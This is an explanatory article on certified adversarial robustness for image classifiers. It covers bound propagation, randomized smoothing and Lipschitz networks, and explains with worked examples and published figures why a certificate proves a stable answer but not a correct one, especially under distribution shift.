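# Robustness and accuracy as distinct properties: why a certified classifier can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs

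## Accuracy, robustness certificates and unfamiliar inputs

Accuracy and robustness are different properties of a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A classifier's accuracy is how often its answers are right. It is robust at a given input if small changes to that input don't change its answer. Since the late 2010s, researchers have been able to prove robustness one input at a time, and they call such a proof a robustness certificate. No comparable method proves that an answer is right. The difference matters most for inputs unlike those used to train and test the classifier.

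### Standard accuracy

The usual teaching example is a neural network, f, that classifies handwritten digits. Its input, x, is a 28 by 28 grid of grey values from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The network computes a score for each of the ten digits and outputs the digit with the highest score, written argmax f(x). Each training image has a label, the class that someone recorded as correct. Engineers adjust the network's weights until the label gets the highest score for as many training images as possible. The network's standard accuracy is the share of unmodified images it classifies correctly in a test set, a separate batch of labelled images not used in training.

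Small networks exceed 99% accuracy on MNIST. Two harder datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, are common in the research. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes, so random guessing would score 0.1%.

Standard accuracy measures how a network performs on a particular test set. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so a digit classifier's score of 99% is good evidence of how it will perform on more digits from that source, but weak evidence for digits from elsewhere. The score also does not guarantee that the network will still classify the test digits correctly after tiny, well-chosen changes.

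### Adversarial examples

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, traces the discovery of such alterations to Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group, which worked independently in 2013 and 2014. Szegedy's group coined the name "adversarial example". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined the term as an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that leads a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. In the field's standard example, as described in the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a network classified a photograph of a panda as "panda" with 57.7% confidence, but as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change that no human eye could detect.

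Random noise rarely produces such a change unless the noise is large, but an attacker can use the network's gradients to find one with little computation. Newer architectures have the same weakness. *T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defending vision-language models (networks that relate pictures to text), describes these models as highly vulnerable.

The best-known countermeasure is adversarial training, in which engineers search for damaging alterations as the network trains and add them to the training data. This makes attacks much harder, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust, because a failed search doesn't show that a better one would fail. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example from MNIST in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked an apparently robust network at an image of an eight, using 200 optimisation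 steps and ten random restarts, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same small region then found an image that the network classified as a two. Researchers want proofs of robustness because attacks can miss images like this one.

### What a certificate asserts

A proof needs an exact definition of "small change". Researchers choose a norm, which measures the distance between two inputs, and consider the norm ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. Most work uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, so an ℓ2 ball allows a large change to a few pixels or a slight one to many. *Certified Adversarial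 Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

A certificate for one norm may give only a weak guarantee for another. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 has radius 1/√3072, or about 0.018, which is less than five steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Rotating an image by a few degrees usually moves it outside both balls.

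With the ball fixed, the certificate for an input x is the statement

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x).

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, state the property in this form. The certified radius at x is the largest ε for which a method can prove the property. This radius is a lower bound, so the nearest input with a different answer may be much farther from x.

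The statement equates two of the network's answers and does not include the true label. If the network takes a seven for a one, the statement can still hold, and it then guarantees that slightly altered copies of the seven are also classified as ones. A classifier that gives every input the same class satisfies the statement everywhere, at any radius. In their definitions, Brau and colleagues distinguish a "stable" prediction, which a certificate establishes, from a "correct" one. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object to the common description of a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the starting point is a clean, correctly classified input. The radius bounds the distance to the nearest input that the network assigns to another class, and if the starting point is misclassified, that other class may be the right one.

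Some papers obscure the distinction between robustness and accuracy by defining robustness differently. Gowal and colleagues require argmax f(x′) to equal the true label throughout the ball, as do Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. This is stronger than requiring a constant prediction, because the ball includes x itself and the network must therefore classify x correctly. But a person has to supply the true label, so this property can be checked only for labelled inputs.

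### Three ways to obtain one

Exact verification, which either proves the property or produces a counterexample, is NP-complete for ordinary networks, and in the worst case the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Practical methods compute a safe radius that may be smaller than the true one, and they sometimes return no certificate for an input at which the network is robust.

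Bound propagation computes limits on the network's output for all inputs in the ball, layer by layer. Consider a single neuron that receives two values, multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1, adds the results, and subtracts 0.5. For the input (0.6, 0.2), its value is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5. If ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, each input value can change by at most 0.1, so the neuron's value can change by at most (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3 and lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Most networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves this interval unchanged. If a positive output means class A, this proves that every input in the ball belongs to class A. At ε = 0.2 the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1, the ReLU turns it into 0 to 1.1, and the proof fails. In this case the ball does contain an input outside class A, since (0.4, 0.4) gives −0.1 before the ReLU.

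Gowal and colleagues apply these two rules, one for the weighted sum and one for the ReLU, through every layer. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. However, the bounds can be too wide because the method treats neurons as if they varied independently. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. In an ordinary network, this excess width accumulates over many layers until the bounds are useless.

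One remedy is to train the network so that its intervals stay tight, though Kaulen and colleagues note that this typically lowers standard accuracy. Another is to split the ball into smaller cases and bound each one separately. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines tighter bounds with splitting, and Le and Cao allowed it five minutes per input on a four-layer network.

Randomized smoothing avoids any analysis of the network's interior. It makes a new classifier out of an existing one, the base classifier, by majority vote: add random Gaussian noise to x many times, classify every noisy copy, and return the most frequent class. The noise has standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy falls in the winning class and pB the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote has the same winner everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

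r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two positions are 2.326 and −2.326, and r = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

The formula is easiest to understand with two classes. Suppose we know only that 99% of the noisy copies of x land in class A. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the input, with the other class on the far side. For 99% of the copies to fall on the near side, the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations from x, a distance of 2.326 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16. As the attacker moves the input towards the boundary, the share of noisy copies in A falls, reaching 50% at the boundary. Any other arrangement consistent with the 99% figure would require the attacker to move the input at least as far.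 Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the same two probabilities.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate class and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit for pA, with a 0.1% chance that the resulting certificate is false. They set pB to 1 − pA, which reduces the formula to r = σΦ⁻¹(pA), and the procedure abstains if the limit for pA is not above one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that this simplification is safe but can waste information. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.26, while the simplified one gives no certificate. The number of samples also limits the certified radius, which cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5, even if all 100,000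 copies agree. The sampling is slow, and certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

Smoothing itself introduces a small distribution shift. At moderately high σ, the distribution of noisy photographs hardly overlaps with that of natural ones, so there is no particular reason to expect a base classifier trained only on clean pictures to classify noisy copies well. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy pictures. The theorem holds even without that training, since it assumes nothing about the base classifier, but the vote may then be stable for the wrong class.

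The last method builds the network so that its scores cannot change quickly as the input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L × d. For a network with a known constant, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm as the margin between the two highest scores, divided by L√2. If L = 1 and the top scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.5/1.414 ≈ 0.35. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network and no sampling.

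Every standard network without attention layers has some Lipschitz constant L, but the easy way to estimate it, multiplying the constants of the separate layers, usually gives a figure far too high and certified radii close to zero. Designers therefore constrain each layer during training to keep L at 1. Brau and colleagues show why the margin alone doesn't indicate how robust a prediction is. Around one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. They also warn that the theorem concerns exact numbers, while a certifier is a program with rounding errors and approximations. A formal check of one widely cited implementation found flaws that an attacker could exploit to obtain false certificates.

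Which method to use depends largely on the norm. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for ℓ2 changes, while the main work on bound propagation concerns ℓ∞. All three methods compute certificates without using the input's true label. Bound propagation uses the weights, the input and ε; smoothing uses the base classifier's votes; and the Lipschitz method uses two scores and a constant.

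### Measures that bring the label back

Researchers combine accuracy and robustness when they want a single figure for a whole model. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of labelled test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at r. It equals standard accuracy at r = 0 and cannot rise as r grows. The average certified radius, or ACR, is the mean certified radius over the test set, with wrong predictions counted as zero.

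Suppose a model certifies its predictions on five test images at radii 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 1.5, and only the last prediction is wrong. Standard accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 40%, because only the first two images are both classified correctly and certified at that radius. With the wrong prediction counted as 0, the average certified radius (ACR) is (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0)/5 = 0.5. The fifth image is a certified error, a wrong prediction with a valid certificate, and it has the largest radius. Without the labels, someone could see that three of the five images are certified at 0.5 but could not tell which of the three predictions is wrong.

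Published results show how far apart the two accuracies are in practice. The figures here come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled Lipschitz networks up to two billion parameters, and from 2019 work on smoothing.

| Model | Test set | ℓ2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
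| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The smoothing figures are based on 500 ImageNet images and on certificates that hold with high probability, whereas the Lipschitz certificates are deterministic.

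Standard accuracy also does not predict certified accuracy. Le and Cao trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. All ten reached about 99.4% standard accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then tried to certify 100 test images per network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007. The average success rate was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Ten networks is a small sample, but a spread about 500 times wider is hard to attribute to sample size.

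In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach an arbitrarily high ACR, given enough samples. They also showed that improvements on easy images raise ACR far more than improvements on hard ones. At σ = 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. They urge the field to stop using ACR and instead report how pA varies over the test set.

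Certified accuracy does not have that fault, but like the ACR it needs a label for every input, and a deployed system has no labels. Cullen and colleagues point out that many academic papers assume knowledge of the true class without saying so, which makes a certificate seem to guarantee more than it does. In use, the system has a prediction, a radius, and a certified accuracy measured earlier on other inputs. How useful that figure is depends on how closely the new inputs resemble the earlier ones.

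### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. An individual input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD). The term covers three situations that call for different treatment, and the digit reader can illustrate all three.

In the first case, the input is a corrupted image of a known class, such as a seven with a blurred outline, a coffee stain or scanner noise. It still has a right answer. Corruption that looks mild can move an image much further than a certificate covers. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by a tenth of the full range leaves it recognisable but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. The larger of the two CIFAR-10 radii in the table above is 0.42, so a certificate of that size for the original picture does not cover the brightened one.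 The brightened picture can receive its own certificate, but that only guarantees that images close to it get the same class as it does.

The second situation is a known class in a new setting. Many people write a seven with a bar through the stem. If the training digits came from a country where few people do, a barred seven is unfamiliar even when the image is clean. The same thing happens when a hospital buys a different scanner, or when a car crosses into a country with different road markings. As in the first situation, a right answer exists, but the old test score may not carry over. Cullen and colleagues say the certification benchmarks have this problem too, because geographic and cultural biases in how people assembled the standard image collections limit how far results on them transfer to other contexts.

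Accuracy has its ordinary meaning for both barred and stained sevens. Anyone who collects and labels images of either kind can measure the share that the network classifies correctly, as well as its certified accuracy on them.

The third situation is an input of no known class, such as the letter K. Argmax still returns one of the ten digits, all of which are wrong. Accuracy has no meaning for such an input because it has no correct class. The right response is to reject it, and systems that need to do this add an OOD detector, which scores how unlike the training data each input is and rejects those beyond a threshold. Engineers judge a detector by two error rates, the share of letters it accepts and the share of genuine digits it rejects.

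The borders between the three are not sharp. With enough blur, a seven is no longer recognizable, and rejection becomes the better response to a corrupted image too. Randomized smoothing abstains when the vote among noisy copies of an input is close, which is easily mistaken for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. But if nearly all the noisy copies of a letter K are classified as fours, smoothing returns a confident "four" with a large certified radius.

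## What the definitions imply: a stable answer need not be correct

To judge whether a small change has made a classifier fail, we must compare its answer on the changed input with a reference answer. Researchers have used three different reference answers, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature by this choice. The choice determines whether a stable wrong answer counts as a failure.

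### Three definitions of failure

Let h be the classifier and c the function that gives every input its true class. Let x be an input and x′ an altered copy within distance r of it. The altered copy is a failure by

- *prediction change* if h(x′) ≠ h(x), meaning that the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original;
- *corrupted instance* if h(x′) ≠ c(x), meaning that the answer differs from the true class of the original;
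- *error region* if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), meaning that the answer differs from the true class of the altered copy itself.

An image of a seven can fail by some of these definitions and pass by others.

| What happens to the seven | h(x) | h(x′) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alteration causes an error | 7 | 1 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| The classifier is wrong before and after | 1 | 1 | No failure | Failure | Failure |
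| The alteration happens to correct an error | 1 | 7 | Failure | No failure | No failure |
| The alteration turns the 7 into a genuine 1, and the answer stays the same | 7 | 7 | No failure | No failure | Failure |

The three comparisons give the same result whenever h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are all the same class. That takes two assumptions. Diochnos and colleagues call the first initial correctness: the classifier is right about the original input. They call the second truth proximity: no change this small alters the true class. Add a certificate, and the classifier is right throughout the ball, by the chain

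h(x′) = h(x) = c(x) = c(x′).

The certificate proves only the first equality. The last usually holds for photographs and small radii, because a person sees the same object in both pictures. So in most applications, whether the classifier is correct throughout the ball depends on the middle equality, h(x) = c(x), which means that the classifier classifies x correctly. If it is false and the other two hold, the classifier is wrong on every input in the ball.

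### Which definition a certificate addresses

The definitions also differ in how many labels they require to check. Prediction change requires none. Corrupted instance requires only the label of x, an advantage that *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) points out. Error region requires a label for every altered copy, and Wang, Webb and Rainforth note in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) that these labels are usually unavailable.

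A deployed system has no labels, so the certificates it computes cover only prediction change. An input can have a valid certificate and still fail by either of the other definitions.

Diochnos and colleagues still recommend the error-region definition, because a definition should describe what one cares about, and how to estimate it is a separate problem. They test each definition on a perfect classifier, one with h = c everywhere. This classifier never fails by the error-region definition, but it can fail often by the other two, because some inputs lie close to a true border between classes, and crossing that border changes the right answer. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers the extreme case, where the ball covers every possible input. The perfect classifier then has the fewest error-region failures, but the classifier with the fewest corrupted-instance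 failures is one that always gives the same answer. With two classes, any classifier that gives both answers somewhere fails on every input by the corrupted-instance definition, while a constant one fails only on inputs of the other class.

A family of simple rules analysed by Diochnos and colleagues shows how far the measures can diverge. The input is a string of bits, and a rule answers 1 only if every bit on its list is 1. Distance is the number of flipped bits. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits, and the learned rule lists those 5 and 95 others. On random strings the learned rule almost always answers 0, which is right about 97% of the time because the true answer is 1 for only one string in 32. By their formula for prediction change, it takes 50 flips on average to change the learned rule's answer. But it takes only 2.5 flips on average to set the 5 bits on the true list to 1, and the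 learned rule is then almost certainly wrong. Its measured robustness is therefore twenty times higher if the true answer is ignored. These numbers are invented, but Diochnos and colleagues report that the learned list is also much longer than the true one for many true rules when the learner is FIND-S, a textbook algorithm. FIND-S starts with every bit on the list and removes bits only when it meets a training example whose true answer is 1. Such examples are rare unless the true list is very short, so unnecessary bits stay on the learned list.

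### The constant classifier

A classifier that ignores its input is the simplest example of stability without correctness. Suppose a test set has ten classes with equal numbers of images, and the classifier always answers "three". Bound propagation certifies it at any radius, because the score for "three" exceeds the others everywhere in the ball. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, so the Lipschitz formula sets no limit on the radius either. In randomized smoothing, the classifier labels every noisy copy "three", and only the number of copies limits the radius. The classifier is certified on every input but is right on only 10% of the test images. It never fails under the prediction-change definition, but under the corrupted-instance definition it fails on 90% of the images at every radius, including zero.

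Cullen and colleagues use a noisier version, a classifier that returns the same class 75% of the time regardless of the input. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of about 0.34.

The same point holds for every classifier, not just for a program like this one, which nobody would deploy. If the true classes of the inputs were different but the network stayed the same, all its certificates would remain valid, because c appears nowhere in them, but its accuracy could be as low as zero. Certificates alone therefore cannot put a lower limit on accuracy.

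A score that combines radius with correctness can still rank a constant classifier above a more accurate one. Sun and colleagues compared two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One always gives the same answer, so it is right half the time. The other is right on every input and assigns 90% of the noisy copies to the correct class. With 50 noisy copies per input, the constant classifier has the higher average certified radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies, the more accurate classifier leads, 0.756 to 0.750. With 200, the constant classifier is ahead again, 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead for every larger number.

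### Splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an equation that shows exactly where certificates can help. They define robust error as the share of inputs that have at least one wrongly classified input in the surrounding ball, judged by the original's label. This is the corrupted-instance definition. The original is itself in the ball, so an input can count in two ways. Either the classifier is wrong about the original, or it is right about the original and wrong about some altered copy. These cases exclude each other, and therefore

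robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is 100% minus standard accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes.

A certificate at radius ε proves that the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε of the input. A correctly classified input with this certificate does not count towards the boundary error, but a misclassified input counts towards the natural error whatever its certified radius. A classifier certified at radius ε on every input would therefore have a robust error equal to its natural error. The constant classifier is an example, with both errors at 90%.

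Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier had 67% standard accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Its natural error was thus 33% and its robust error at most 51%, so by the equation its boundary error was at most 18 points. Mistakes on unaltered photographs make up nearly two-thirds of the 51%.

Robust error can also rank a worse classifier above a better one, because it uses the original input's label for every altered copy. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the true class alternates in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%. The error-region definition would reverse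 this ranking, because the perfect classifier is also right in the neighbouring stripe.

### A thousand inputs, before and after a shift

Suppose a system classifies 1,000 inputs of the kind it was trained on, then 1,000 from an unfamiliar setting, and tries to certify each answer at the same radius. Someone later labels all 2,000 inputs.

| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified | 700 | 400 |
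| Correct, not certified | 150 | 100 |
| Wrong and certified | 30 | 200 |
| Wrong, not certified | 120 | 300 |
| Standard accuracy | 85% | 50% |
| Share certified | 73% | 60% |
| Certified accuracy | 70% | 40% |
| Chance that a certified answer is right | 96% | 67% |

The certified answers are less accurate on shifted data, where 400 of 600 are right, than on familiar data, where 700 of 730 are. Every certificate in both columns is still valid, meaning that no alteration within the stated radius would change the classifier's answer.

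Natural error rises from 15% to 50%, while the upper bound on boundary error, given by the share of inputs that are correct but not certified, falls from 15% to 10%. An engineer who looked only at boundary error, the part of the problem that certificates address, would conclude that the system had improved.

Certified errors are common even on familiar data. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) applied randomized smoothing to two classifiers and tested them on 2,048 ImageNet pictures. One was a ResNet-50, an older design. The other was a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and a program removed noise from the pictures before the transformer classified them. They report the share of pictures certified and the certified accuracy, and the difference is the share certified but wrong.

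| Model | ℓ2 radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified and wrong | Wrong, as a share of certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 11.3% | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 7.0% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 23.7% | 30% |
| Vision transformer | 0.50 | 68.4% | 51.6% | 16.8% | 25% |
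| Vision transformer | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 11.6% | 19% |

At radius 0.25, the transformer's share of certified answers is 14 percentage points higher than the ResNet's, but its share of answers that are both certified and correct is only 1.6 points higher. Almost all of the additional certificates therefore belong to wrong answers. Part of the difference in certified share may come from sampling, since Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per picture for the transformer and 2,000 for the ResNet. For both models, the proportion of wrong answers falls as the radius grows, so the radius is related to correctness on this test set.

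*Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, by Merkli, Bielik and colleagues, describes the same problem in models trained for robustness. These models are often robust but inaccurate on many samples, which the researchers say gives a false sense of safety, so they trained models to be robust only where they are accurate.

### The nearest change of class

Because a certificate measures only the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, an image that someone has already attacked can also have a certificate. Cullen and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that a certificate of size ε may belong to the correct class or an incorrect one, so its existence does not show whether anyone has tampered with the input.

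Suppose an attacker moves an image of a seven by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, and the classifier now labels it a one. The system receives only the altered image and certifies "one" within a radius of 0.3. The certificate is valid because the original seven, at a distance of 0.5, lies outside that radius. The system could not have certified a radius of 0.6, which would have included the original image, because the classifier labels that image differently.

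If the system certifies an incoming image at 0.6, no attacker limited to changes of 0.6 can have flipped the answer. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, the standard use of a certificate is to apply it to each incoming input, altered or not, and abstain when it fails. When the system does answer, it gives the same answer it would have given on the unaltered input, even if that answer is wrong. In their tutorial on Lipschitz networks, Brau and colleagues write that a model confidently wrong at an input is guaranteed only to remain confidently wrong nearby. They add that to certify correctness, the model would need access to the truth at the moment of prediction, and that no current approach comes close.

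Theorem 1 is a claim about what is possible, and the constant classifier is enough to prove it. Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a practitioner can act on. They grant that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because these inputs tend to lie near decision boundaries, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. Their claim about absent certificates doesn't follow from the theorem. In the hypothetical shifted data, certified answers are right 67% of the time and uncertified ones 25%, so a certificate there would be useful evidence of correctness, though not proof. Whether real certificates are similarly informative has to be measured, and the result for one kind of data may not hold for another.

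### Does certified accuracy solve the problem?

Most papers report certified accuracy, which already excludes wrong answers, so stable mistakes don't raise a classifier's score. The constant classifier, for example, scores 10% on ten balanced classes, however large its radii. Wang and colleagues observe that measures for a single input usually concern whether the prediction changes, while adversarial accuracy, a measure for a whole model, concerns misclassification.

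The labels that make this possible belong to the test set. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that a classifier is both right and robust on an input and label drawn from a distribution D, and certified accuracy estimates that probability from below. The figure may be quite different for another distribution. In the hypothetical table it is 70% on familiar data and 40% on shifted data, so an operator who quotes the 70% for shifted data overstates the result, even though the 70% was measured correctly.

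Without labels, the operator can still count the certified inputs, and certified accuracy cannot exceed their share of all inputs. When that share falls to 60%, the operator can tell that the old figure of 70% is no longer right, but not that the true figure is 40%. If the system had certified 730 of the shifted inputs, 400 correctly and 330 wrongly, the operator could not have detected the drop in certified accuracy from the count.

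A method proposed by Zargarbashi and colleagues illustrates the difference between robustness and accuracy. They replace the slow smoothing certificate with a quick test and set its threshold so that, on average, it approves at most a chosen share (5% by default) of inputs whose answer an alteration has flipped. Setting the threshold takes only a few hundred unlabelled images. The guarantee weakens if the data change, but they suggest resetting the threshold on a few recent inputs. This doesn't require labels either, because they define an error as a change in prediction. Updating a certified accuracy figure would require the true classes of the recent inputs.

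## Theorems and benchmarks on whether robustness costs accuracy

A stable answer can be wrong, but a classifier might still be both very robust and very accurate. Researchers have proved that robustness and accuracy conflict on some kinds of data and are compatible on others. In practice, certified networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, even on inputs like their training data.

### Data on which the two conflict

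In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an artificial two-class task. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features. The first feature equals y with probability p (they suggest 0.95) and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is a small number.

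Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features and η = 0.03. The sign of any one of them matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so a classifier that predicts the sign of the average and ignores the strong feature is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from all the weak features. This moves their means from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack. All of its error is natural error, whereas nearly all of the averaging classifier's robust error is boundary error.

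No cleverer combination of features escapes the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's standard accuracy on this task is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 0.95 × 0.01/0.05 = 19% robust accuracy. At 96% standard accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which the strong-feature classifier attains. Raising standard accuracy from that classifier's 95% to 99% therefore lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

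The proof considers an input with label +1 whose strong feature is also +1. When an attacker shifts its weak features, it looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 with a misleading strong feature. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, but it needs to answer +1 to the attacked input and −1 to the unaltered one. Inputs with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a total error of 1% can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that look like them. Those are 95% of all attacked inputs, so accuracy under attack is at most 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution itself.

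*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that, under its own definition, this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. The numbers above support this objection. For a typical disguised input, the weak features favour class −1 so strongly that, even after counting the strong feature, the odds in favour of that class are over three million to one. It is therefore sensible for a classifier to change its answer, and this counts as a failure only under a definition that keeps the original input's label. But the 19% limit still applies to certified accuracy at radius 0.06, because a certificate of that radius requires the same answer before and after the disguise.

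### Data on which they do not

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call data r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for such data there is always a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r.

The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. For an unaltered input, the distance to its own class is zero and the distance to every other class is at least 2r. After a change smaller than r, its own class is less than r away and every other class is more than r away, so the classification stays correct. Dividing these distances by r gives scores that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

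Yang and colleagues tested whether real images satisfy the assumption by computing the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. These included SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual attack radius |
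|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual radius. The figures exclude a few bad images, such as an SVHN image that appears twice with different labels.

The two theorems do not contradict each other, because no dataset satisfies the assumptions of both. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features are normally distributed, so any combination of their values can occur in either class. The attacker can also change an input enough to make one class look like the other. Yang and colleagues assume a gap between the classes that the attacker cannot cross.

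The measurements suggest that the benchmark images are of the second kind, at least at the usual radii. But they cover only the images in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that closer pairs may exist in the wider population. Their theorem also doesn't provide a way to train a classifier, because it requires the distance to every possible image of a class, and a finite training set contains only some of those images.

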